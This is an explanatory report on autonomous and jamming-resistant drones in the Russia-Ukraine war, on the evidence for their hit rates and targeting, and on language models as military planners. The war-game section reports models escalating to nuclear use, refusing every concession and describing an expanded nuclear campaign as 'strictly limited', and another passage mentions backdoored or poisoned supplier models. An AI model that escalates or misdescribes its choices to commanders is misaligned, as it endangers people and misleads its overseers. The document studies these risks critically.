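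Both sides tried several remedies at once, including drones guided by cable. These became so common that the Modern War Institute described treetops littered with discarded fibre. The cable carries video and commands until impact, so the pilot can still turn the drone away if the target proves to be wrong.

The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, offers another remedy. It shows the pilot how strong the signal is compared with the interference. When the signal fades, the pilot can tell the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. The drone doesn't attack anything while it is out of contact.

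With terminal guidance, the drone steers itself during the attack. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that both countries had been putting more effort into machine vision, the technology behind terminal guidance, since at least mid-2023. With the VGI-9, the pilot flies to the area, checks the target in an enlarged part of the video and locks on. The software then flies the drone into the target. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections, for instance to strike a tank where its armour is thin.

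Better software has lengthened the part of the attack that nobody supervises. According to CSIS, drones could once recognise a target from about 300 metres, but now do so from an average of 1 km in combat and from 2 km in the best conditions. At 100 km/h, the unsupervised flight lasts 36 seconds from 1 km away and 72 seconds from 2 km. Locking on from farther away defeats a jammer that covers only the target's surroundings, but it leaves more time for a civilian car to pull up beside the target after the pilot's last decision.

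| Type of drone | What it does if jamming cuts the radio link | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted by radio | Usually falls or drifts off course | Everything, for as long as the link lasts |
| Piloted, with cruise control | Flies straight on until contact returns | The target, once contact returns |
| Cable-guided | Carries on, since it has no radio link | Everything up to impact |
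| Terminal guidance | Finishes the attack on the locked target | Which target to attack, but nothing after lock-on if the link fails |
| Target-seeking | Searches and attacks | The area, the types of target and when to launch |

### What the hit rates measure

The best-known estimates come from the same CSIS paper. Front-line operators said most missions by small, cheap drones have a success rate of only 10–15%, and even very skilled pilots usually reach 30–50%. According to the paper's summary, autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Kirichenko (2025), in the US Army War College's online journal, reports a rise in accuracy from 30–50% to around 80%.

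The improvement depends on the pilot's skill. Going from 15% to 75% is a fivefold gain, but a skilled pilot who goes from 40% to 80% only doubles their rate. Much of the benefit seems to come from making beginners as effective as experts. Soldiers can reportedly learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, which fits this explanation.

These are estimates, and no public count of launches and hits appears to support them. CSIS spoke to Ukrainian officials and to Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The officials and operators know the conditions best, but the manufacturers are selling the guidance systems. The summary doesn't break the rates down by target, distance or strength of jamming, and the VGI-9 works best against large targets such as tanks and artillery. If units save their guided drones for those targets and send ordinary ones after running soldiers, the comparison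 will overstate how much the software helps.

It is also unclear which launches count toward the success rate. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, loses 40 before their pilots can lock on, and hits with 45 of the remaining 60. The success rate is 75% among drones that locked on, but 45% among all those launched. Either figure could be useful, but comparing the 75% with a success rate for all piloted launches would exaggerate the gain from lock-on.

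A "hit" may also not destroy the target. The operators expected guided drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", so a drone would probably hit a tank or trench but might miss the spot where a hit would destroy it. The paper also says that guided attacks often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures may be the same estimate as the hit rates in another form, since a unit needs on average about eight drones for one hit at a 12% hit rate and 1.3 at 75%.

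A large improvement is still plausible, because local jamming does most damage in the last few hundred metres, where terminal guidance no longer needs the link. Ukraine's buyers seem to have been convinced. In 2024 they began purchasing 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million the country built that year. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in Breaking Defense that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Her estimate covers what the military hoped to buy, not how many such drones reached the front.

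The most useful missing comparison is between the hit rates of cable-guided drones and drones with terminal guidance. The 70% that Vivdych reports for the National Guard is the share of its drones that use cables, not their hit rate. If the two types hit about as often, a person can stay in the loop within a cable's reach with little loss of effectiveness. If cable-guided drones hit much less often, perhaps because cables snag or break, the case for letting software finish the attack is stronger.

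### Hitting a target and choosing the right one

Hit rates measure whether a drone reached its chosen target. They don't measure whether the pilot or the software chose well, so a drone that locks on to an ambulance and strikes it counts as a hit.

Better guidance can increase the number of wrongful strikes. If 5% of the chosen targets are wrong, 100 drones with a 15% hit rate will hit fewer than one wrong target on average, while 100 drones with a 75% hit rate will hit nearly four. An army that launched as many drones as before would therefore kill more people by mistake. The ratio of wrong hits to right ones stays the same, so the army could avoid the extra harm by using the better guidance to launch fewer drones.

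Software that recognises a type of object can't determine whether attacking it is lawful. The Ukrainian company ZIR makes a module that can distinguish infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air-defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. But Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so even correctly identifying a tank doesn't show which side its crew is on. A pilot may know that from the map or from other reports, but a drone searching alone needs the information before launch, usually as a boundary around an area with no friendly forces.

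ZIR wants its system to fly into a set zone without communications and find targets there. The company's published performance figures include a precision of roughly 90 cm, attacks on targets moving at up to 64 km/h, and a three-mile test flight that returned to its starting point without GPS. These figures suggest that the drone can navigate and hit a moving truck, but they don't measure how well it finds targets or how often it would mistake a farmer's truck for a military one.

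Such mistakes become more likely when the same software also has to search for targets. For example, in a district with 10 missile launchers and 1,000 civilian lorries, software that recognises 90% of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the lorries for launchers would pick out 9 launchers and 10 lorries, so more than half of its targets would be lorries. With terminal guidance, a pilot has usually found one launcher and pointed the drone at it, so the software doesn't have to classify the lorries.

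### Decoys, bad weather and friendly forces

Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery. The CSIS paper lists decoys and camouflage among the main weaknesses of automatic target recognition, but it also says AI can spot decoys that fool the human eye. Both could be true of different decoys or different software, but the paper's summary and its account of target recognition give no test results showing how often decoys fool the software or how often it spots them.

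Some sensors should help, such as the thermal camera on Skydio's newer scout drone, which can show whether a vehicle's engine has run recently or the vehicle has stood abandoned. An inflatable tank has no engine, though an enemy can put a heater inside it. Cheap attack drones often carry much poorer cameras, and many still use low-resolution analogue video.

Fog, rain, snow, darkness and the dense towns of eastern Ukraine all make recognition harder. In those towns, CSIS says, sophisticated sensors and well-trained operators "often get confused". Ukrainian developers respond by retraining their software on fresh footage from the front. They prefer small models that run on cheap chips and need relatively little data, which makes updates quick. But snow may fall before a model trained on green summer fields is updated, and a model that works well on one part of the front may do badly on another.

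The makers of a Ukrainian system that identifies aircraft and drones by sound need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type. Recognising vehicles with a drone's camera is a different problem, but an enemy who changes a vehicle's appearance also gains some time before the software is updated. A pilot who sees something unfamiliar can ask a colleague or leave it alone, whereas target-seeking software can leave it alone only if its designers have trained it to reject what it doesn't recognise.

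There is just as little evidence on friendly fire. Neither side appears to have published how many of its own soldiers or vehicles its drones have hit after losing contact, or how many they have hit while a person was piloting them. Without the second figure, nobody can tell whether human pilots hit their own side less often.

### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a drone said to have chosen its own target is a Russian attack on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Russian operators had programmed the drone, a small Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station. Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe it was meant to choose its exact target there by itself, most likely the propane tanks.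 It hit a wall and exploded.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes drones that carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside, with stored images of the terrain for navigation. They also said the code showed which kinds of object the drones had been trained to recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed that the modules in reporters' photographs were its product.

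The code is the most important part of this evidence because its list of target types suggests that the drone was choosing between objects. Without that list, a drone with a camera, a small computer and no antenna might only be comparing the ground with stored images to reach a fixed point. Ukrainian officials described the code to reporters, and publishing it would let outside experts check their reading. The New York Times article shows modules from two drones that failed to explode, but not the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The case for autonomous targeting is strong but still depends on investigators from one side of the war.

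This case is weaker evidence that software confuses civilians with soldiers. People chose the petrol station, and local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps, as well as at military recruitment centres. The drone then failed to reach whatever it was aiming for. A supervisor with a working video link might have seen a young woman running and turned the drone away, but only if they wanted to spare civilians, and Russian weapons under closer human control have killed thousands of civilians.

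Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone's makers had trained it "in virtual reality to track specific objects". Simulated images are easy to produce in large numbers, but they may leave out the walls, cables, smoke and people found on a real street, which could affect how well the drone recognizes objects there.

### How common fully autonomous attacks are

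Some claims that autonomous attacks are routine come from loose use of the word "autonomous". Ukraine has no official definition of an autonomous weapon, and its forces often use the term to mean "uncrewed". In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, they attacked without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and small drones, but people controlled the machines remotely. Even the Lyutyi, a long-range drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of Ukraine's successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, was not fully autonomous in early 2025. Its operators worked from a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages and mostly steered the final approach by hand.

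Other reports leave out who chose the target. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, retelling a Wall Street Journal story from 2025, describes three drones that flew to a Russian position and decided together when to strike. Choosing the moment is a step towards autonomy, but a person may still have picked the position. According to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), an analyst in Ukraine's 413th drone regiment describes drones that finish their missions after jamming cuts the link. This could be terminal guidance, where a drone steers itself to a target that a person has already chosen.

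Swift Beat, a company belonging to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the Bumblebee drone. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses it with or without a pilot, including under jamming, and that its AI helps to tell targets apart, lock on and steer. The drone may also attack targets that no person has picked, but the article doesn't say how often.

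The most direct Ukrainian claim is that in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, ten drones reportedly cut their own links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Small Wars Journal points out that the claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker with a commercial interest in such weapons, and the government hasn't confirmed it. Ukraine's later tests in Crimea have a better source, the former defence minister Fedorov, but he described them as tests, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them.

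Russia's drones in Zaporizhzhia are the strongest evidence on the other side. Ukraine says Russia has been testing them there since May. Three days before the fatal attack, a Ukrainian specialist known as "Flash" was already warning that Russia was using the autonomous version in large numbers (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). The attacks came in waves, so this was more than a single experiment. But Zaporizhzhia is one city, and no public count shows how many of the drones chose their own targets.

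People who work with the technology describe something more limited. A National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls it "task-level autonomy", meaning software that tracks, helps with navigation or completes the final approach. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported in September that AI still can't fully replace the operator. The Cipher Brief also finds full autonomy rare. Overall, the evidence indicates that weapons routinely complete attacks without contact. They have almost certainly also attacked targets no person selected, but the evidence doesn't show that such attacks are routine across the war.

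Fighting elsewhere in 2026 has so far added little evidence. The Cipher Brief reports that both sides in the war with Iran have used thousands of cheap semi-autonomous attack drones, but it doesn't give their hit rates or say what they did after losing contact.

### Records that would allow a fair comparison

To compare how well unsupervised and supervised drones distinguish targets from other objects, investigators would need records of every launch, including the failures. The most useful records would be the onboard video and a log of each object the software classified, its label and confidence score, and which object the drone attacked. The log would also need the time, the position, the software version and the moment contact ended. Records of rejected objects matter as much as records of those struck, because software that attacks nearly everything will also attack nearly every real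 target.

One-way drones usually destroy their logs and video when they explode. Small Wars Journal warns that attacks without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. The drones that survive are often the ones that malfunctioned, so they are a poor sample. A second drone could film the attack, or the weapon could keep transmitting video, since jamming often blocks commands to the weapon before it blocks video from it. Drones that drop a bomb and return would provide even better records because they bring back the whole log.

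Ukraine encrypts its drone software so that Russia can't copy it, but this also means that only Ukraine can read what a recovered drone recorded. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could examine the Russian module because it wasn't encrypted. A government could keep its code secret and still give the video and target logs to a trusted reviewer.

Reviewers would then compare supervised and unsupervised attacks on similar targets, in similar terrain, weather and jamming. They would classify each target as military, civilian, friendly, decoy or unidentifiable, without knowing whether a person or a machine had selected it. Unidentifiable targets need to be reported too, because a force could otherwise make its record look better by leaving them out.

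Ukraine could begin studying how unsupervised weapons choose targets without launching any. It already has a large library of annotated combat footage, and researchers could run target-seeking software on recordings of piloted missions to see what the software would have attacked. They would also need footage from ordinary search flights over places with no enemy, because pilots tend to point their cameras at likely targets, while a drone searching alone would spend most of its time looking at other things.

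## Language models as military planners: the case for and against

A weapon that loses contact follows orders written beforehand, and a large language model could help write them. These models learn from vast amounts of text and can generate new text, including plans. The evidence supports using them to draft plans that staff have time to check before launch. It gives little support for letting a model replan an attack after contact ends, when no person can check the result.

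### Three different jobs

Drafting means producing courses of action, the candidate plans that a military staff presents to its commander for a decision. Translating means turning a commander's order into instructions a machine can follow, such as a search area, a list of target types and a time to stop. Replanning means changing the plan aboard a platform that has lost contact and met something its orders don't cover.

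| Job | Who can check the output | How long they have | Effect of jamming or radio silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting plans for a staff | The staff, with maps, weapon data and legal advice | Minutes to days | None, if the model runs on the staff's own computers |
| Translating orders for a machine | The person who gave the order | Seconds to minutes | None before launch; later changes need a working uplink |
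| Replanning aboard | No person, only other software on the platform | Often seconds | Rules out any model that doesn't fit aboard |

A boat keeping radio silence can't query a remote language model, and jamming may prevent a boat from receiving the model's answer. Staff on a warship keeping radio silence can't query a remote model either, but a ship has room for its own server. Using a remote model also makes a force dependent on the supplier, and Anthropic, for example, has tried to limit military uses by contract.

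A drone has room only for a small model. Majeed and Majid (2026), in *CommandSwarm*, tested eleven openly available models that turn spoken or typed commands into behaviour for groups of robots. The models had 6.7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), each stored in four bits. Such a model takes up roughly 3.4 to 7 gigabytes plus working memory, which some small onboard computers can hold. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) mentions MilChat, a military assistant built on a model of similar size, which gives information about enemy equipment without a network connection. The best remote models are far larger, so their results are weak evidence of what a drone could do alone.

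### Why a staff might want one

A commander's judgment becomes outdated as the situation changes, so a plan written faster can be safer. If people need 19 minutes to write a plan and software needs one minute, the software can use information that is 18 minutes newer. A lorry at 60 km/h covers 18 km in that time. The gain matters most just before a force goes silent, because correcting the plan becomes much harder afterwards. Time spent checking the plan reduces the gain.

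Software can also suggest options that people overlook. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger recalls that he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needed to investigate something. A satellite might do the job without endangering the aircraft.

A model could prepare many more contingency plans, which is the benefit most specific to lost links. The armed boat that met the surrendering frigate might lose its uplink, satellite positioning or camera. Each can work or fail, which makes eight combinations. If the right response also differs between the fishing grounds, a ferry route and open water, there are 24 cases. A hurried staff would probably write one rule for all of them. A model could draft a plan for each, and an officer who spent a minute on each plan would finish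 in under half an hour. The boat would then carry instructions that a person had already read, so it would need no model aboard.

### COA-GPT and the cost of fixed orders

In *COA-GPT*, US Army researchers Goecks and Waytowich (2024) ran an early test of language models as planners. They gave versions of GPT-4 some army doctrine, a description of the terrain and a list of units, and asked for plans to cross a river and destroy the defenders. They generated five plans with each version of their system and ran each plan ten times in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The best version scored 3.4% lower on average than a human expert.

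Forces following COA-GPT's plans also lost more units. Each unit got one order at the start and followed it to the end, whereas the expert could change orders throughout the battle and lost the fewest units. Goecks and Waytowich think the fixed orders may explain the difference. A force that loses contact is in much the same position, so the result hints that a fixed plan can increase losses even when the plan is good. The increase would probably be larger against a real enemy, because the defenders in the game only held set positions or flew a set patrol.

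The models in that study are now several generations old. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) continues that research and treats language models as promising for rapid planning. The most useful recent figures on whether plans work come from the US Air Force.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series, companies and military programmers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas writing planning tools. Battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then test the tools in simulated combat. A larger version in May 2026, called MASH, combined several tools.

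| Experiment | Task | People without AI | With AI tools | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Decide what to do about units and events | Baseline | About seven times as fast | Machine errors "on par" with human ones |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Similar to people overall; about 70% valid for one tool |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build full courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool |
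| MASH, May 2026 | Three planning steps in sequence | One task in 50–60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time, by one captain's account | No share of workable plans published |

In the first experiment, a US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. They produced three times as many valid solutions with AI, though practice may explain part of the improvement because the AI run came second.

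Reports of the July experiment differ on how fast the software was. Major General Robert Claude's figures, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), imply that it was 120 times faster than people. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, told DefenseScoop it was 16 times faster. The two officers may have been measuring different things. The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people.

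Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer would need 100 minutes to check the options for a single problem at 20 seconds each. The tools ranked their answers, so in practice a battle manager would look at the first few and trust the ranking for the rest. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that fixing one algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

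The September comparison of 97% with 48% is biased in favour of the machines. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports the 97% for the best tool, while the 48% describes human performance generally. Ohlund listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers gave participants problems outside their normal training, put them under stress and had them absorb about 20 pages of material. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing into a form its software could use. People also had to add the effects of weather by hand, because the simulation couldn't fully include them.

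Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out. If software did all 13 steps and got each right 97% of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrected, about 67% of plans would contain no mistakes.

MASH was a chance to measure how errors build up. Its tools recommended options for dealing with a target, ranked the weapons for each, and added supporting aircraft and other help. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund saying that early trends "strongly mirror our previous successes" in speed. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that the number and quality of plans rose in the second week, but gives no figure for quality. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2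 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, describes another round that ended in September, but gives no accuracy figures.

The experiments are good evidence that software can draft plans quickly. They are weaker evidence about language models, because the Air Force hasn't identified which of the tools used language models. The published ratings also cover only the plans as written, and don't show how they would have fared after communications were lost.

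### Plausible plans with hidden mistakes

Claude warned that some of the plans from July would not have worked, and that people would have to keep checking them "for the foreseeable future". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for cloud, which can hide the target's heat from the seeker. Such a plan looks plausible because the aircraft can reach the target and the weapon can destroy it, so only someone who considers the weather will object. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in September, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. An expert can finish such a draft, but it is dangerous if it looks complete and no expert is there to check it.

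These mistakes are more dangerous when staff defer to the model. Automation bias affects even people who judge one aircraft at a time, and a planning officer may face hundreds of ranked options, each with a fluent explanation.

An enemy can plant false data in the model itself or in the reports fed to it. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, warn that models and datasets from outside suppliers can carry hidden backdoors or poisoned data into military systems. They add that nobody can test such systems exhaustively, because behaviour may vary with the inputs and conditions. False reports can also mislead a model that has not been tampered with. If decoys lead to a report that three missile launchers are hiding in a wood, the model may offer ten plans that all attack the wood. The commander will seem to have a wide choice, although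 every plan rests on the same false report. Decoys fool human staffs too, but a staff officer may privately doubt the source and go and ask.

A model's sensitivity to wording is hard to explain to a commander. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis scenario, or simply running it again, changed the models' decisions. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which ran eight models through a simulated dispute over Greenland, framing the scenario around coercion raised the rate of escalatory choices from 10.7% to 28.6%. Framing affects people too, but a staff officer who gets the same order twice will usually remember the first answer, while a model run afresh has no record of it. Planners can use this sensitivity by running a request several times in different words and treating any large change in the plan as a warning.

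### War games with models as leaders

Researchers have also tested whether language models make conflicts worse, in studies such as *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), *Human vs. Machine: Behavioral Differences between Expert Humans and Language Models in Wargame Simulations* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) and *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). The 2024 studies are now mainly of historical interest.

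| Study | Models | Games | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, an untuned version of GPT-4 | 150: ten per model in each of three scenarios | Actions of eight invented nations over 14 days |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | 80 per set-up, against 48 teams of human experts | US moves in a crisis with China near Taiwan |
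| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21, with 329 turns | Moves of two nuclear-armed rivals |

In Rivera and colleagues' games, all five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. Sudden jumps in escalation were common and hard to predict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1–0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, used them in about 7%. Rivera and colleagues also warned that officials who use a model only for advice may come to follow it with so little thought that the model in effect makes the decision.

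Lamparth and colleagues compared the models with humans, which the other two studies did not do. The models and 214 national security experts set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to choose holding fire unless fired upon, so they were not uniformly more aggressive, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the new weapon for automated targeting.

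GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often when Lamparth and colleagues included three priorities in the briefing, in this order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. That might be a reasonable reading of an order that puts American lives first, but it would have surprised a commander who had added the third priority to encourage restraint. The simulated discussions between advisers also had what the researchers call "farcical harmony", and describing the advisers as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A staff that asked one model to play several officers debating a plan would probably get little real dissent.

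Payne's study uses much newer models, though their makers have since replaced them. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides of a game against itself, so the 17% represents a single appearance out of six. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, and Payne accepts that the effects of deadline and scenario are hard to separate. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game randomly turned some choices into more extreme ones. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

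An officer who approves a model's proposals by reading only its summaries may misjudge how severe they are. In a game it was about to lose, GPT-5.2 chose the option called an expanded nuclear campaign and described its move as "strictly limited to military targets", which made the proposal sound far milder than it was.

Knowing when the game would end also made models more likely to go to war in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026). Across 320 games, war broke out in 65% of ordinary games, 42.5% of those where the models could communicate, and all of those where they knew there would be exactly ten rounds. Game theory predicts that cooperation will weaken when players know which round is the last, so the models may have been playing competently. But orders for a weapon out of contact usually have a time limit too, so testers should check whether a shorter limit makes a model propose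 more aggressive plans.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that these dangers are manageable. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Cutting its temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 1 to 0.01 lowered the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted lowered the score by 57%, and this added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

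That result rules out the idea that models must escalate. But if 50 words can more than halve aggression, careless or hostile wording might raise it. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the simulated nations still achieved their aims, so a planner that never attacked anyone would score very well.

A simulated crisis can show how a model responds to deadlines, framing and the prospect of losing. Those responses could carry over to planning for a brigade, which also faces deadlines and sometimes loses. The games can't show how often a model would send a drone beyond its fuel or mistake a ferry for a warship, because they include neither fuel nor ferries. They also can't show what a human staff would approve. Payne's models played national leaders, including one inclined to take risks, and might behave differently as planners with no nuclear options. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead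 Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is still no way to verify that a model won't escalate catastrophically. This is a serious objection to letting a model act alone, but a weaker one to having it draft plans that people can reject.

### Ordinary language for groups of drones

Several recent civilian systems accept orders in ordinary language but restrict what the model can do with them. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) describes one that allows 13 actions, including inspect, survey and abort. It marks unclear orders as "unknown" and rejects actions the drone can't perform in its current state, such as landing when it isn't flying. Majeed and Majid pass the model's output through a fixed program that accepts only listed behaviours. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) divides reconnaissance routes among several drones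 and adds an onboard verifier.

*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) compared six models on four simulated missions and found that planning tools and checks during the mission made the models substantially more reliable. The amount of text a model processed was a poor predictor of the quality of the result, so an operator shouldn't take a long chain of reasoning as a sign of a good plan.

The model can choose an action that is on the list but isn't what the commander intended. If a commander tells two drones to "cover the bridge", the model might choose "survey", because "cover" can mean watch. The commander may have meant to protect the soldiers crossing it. The software would accept "survey" because it is on the list and the drones can do it. Reading the instruction back in different words ("watch the bridge and report, without attacking") takes a few seconds and gives the commander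 a fair chance to notice the mistake.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the model stops responding. In *SkySim* (2026), a remote model calculates positions for simulated drones, and if the connection times out, the drones hold the position from the previous command. This is harmless for drones flying in formation, but an armed drone's previous command may have been to attack, so a designer who copied the rule would need to distinguish holding a position from continuing a strike.

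### A model proposes and other software checks

A language model can draft a mission plan, separate software can test it against fixed rules, and a person can approve it if it passes. The checker should be conventional software that calculates fuel and distance, because a second language model might make the same mistakes as the first. It should also test the instructions the weapons will receive, not the model's description of them.

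Suppose a brigade will cross a river at 06:30 over the only bridge that can carry its tanks. The commander orders the staff to stop enemy armour crossing the bridge between 04:00 and 06:00. The model proposes two pairs of loitering munitions, with each pair watching the bridge for an hour and attacking any tank on it. Each munition can fly for 90 minutes at 90 km/h, and a safe route around the enemy's air defences is 60 km long and takes 40 minutes to fly.

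| Check | Rule | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | At most 90 minutes in the air | Fails: 40 minutes' travel and 60 on watch | Passes: 40 minutes' travel and 40 on watch |
| Boundary | Attack only within 200 metres of the bridge | Passes | Passes |
| Timing | Attack only between 04:00 and 06:00 | Passes | Passes |
| No-strike list | Keep attacks 300 metres from listed sites | Passes: the nearest, a clinic, is 700 metres from the bridge | Passes |

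The checker catches the fuel error, which would have left the bridge unwatched for the last ten minutes of each hour. The model then proposes three pairs, launched at 03:20, 04:00 and 04:40, each watching for 40 minutes. Every munition now has ten minutes in reserve, and the plan passes the check.

The plan would still ruin the operation, because tanks destroyed on the bridge would keep the brigade from crossing at 06:30. The model treated stopping the enemy as the purpose, when the commander wanted a usable bridge. The checker can't detect this mistake because the plan satisfies every rule. The boundary rule makes the problem worse by keeping the munitions from attacking tanks on the approach road, where the wrecks would do less harm.

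An officer who knew why the bridge mattered would probably see the problem at once if the screen showed where the tanks would burn, but four green ticks would make it easier to miss. Staff could have the officer write down what the battlefield should look like when the plan ends, before reading the model's answer to the same question. "Bridge blocked by wrecks" would then stand out. Staff could also add a rule against attacks on the bridge itself, but only if someone foresaw the need for it.

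If jamming cuts the links after launch, the approval before launch is the last chance to catch a misreading of the commander's purpose, so more of the time saved by the planning software should go to that approval.

The design is less useful for replanning on board the weapon. A checker can travel with the weapon and reject a new route that leaves the permitted area, but no one is available to clarify what the commander wanted. The safest compromise would let an onboard model choose only among responses that a person approved before launch, such as returning home or moving to another search area. A conventional program could often do that just as well and would be easier to test.

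### Trials for each job

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found few benchmarks that systematically assess how language models behave in military decisions. The Air Force's published figures don't separate the model's contribution from the staff's.

A test of drafting should have experienced staffs plan familiar kinds of missions with the data they would have in war. Researchers would randomly assign each mission to a staff working unaided, with conventional planning software, or with a language model and a checker. Some missions should include a planted false report. Researchers would time each staff until it approved a plan, and judges who didn't know how the plan was made would rate it. A few plans would be enough to detect a gap as wide as 48% against 97% workable, but telling 90% from 95% would take about 430 plans in each group.

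A test of how well a language model translates orders into instructions would start with several hundred real orders, each reworded in five ways. Commanders would say what they had meant, and researchers would count the wrong instructions that passed both the software and the read-back. The test should include ambiguous orders, to which the system should respond with a question. Researchers should also count the clear orders that the system refused, since operators will stop using a system that refuses too often.

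To test a language model's ability to replan aboard a platform that has lost its link, testers could run the same simulated missions twice, once with a small model on the platform's own computer and once with simple rules such as holding fire or returning. Commanders would later review each decision without knowing whether the model or the rules had made it, and say whether they would have approved it with the information the platform had. To pass, the model would have to complete more missions than the simple rules without making more attacks that the commanders would have refused. Some missions should be ones in which the best choice is to return, because the models in Payne's games rarely backed down.

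## Rules on autonomous weapons and whether they can be checked

No treaty covers what a drone must do when it loses its radio link. Governments could have started writing one in November 2026, but they agreed to spend two more years on a text and settle its legal force later. The United States is meanwhile rewriting its own policy. Outsiders will find it hard to check compliance with any resulting rule, because a human supervisor's veto is mostly software, and the weapon's owner can remove it after an inspector leaves.

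### How the Geneva conference ended

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September an expert group under the convention finished three years of work on the elements of a possible agreement. The UN General Assembly had called for the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". A conference of all the parties from 16 to 20 November then had to decide whether to begin negotiations.

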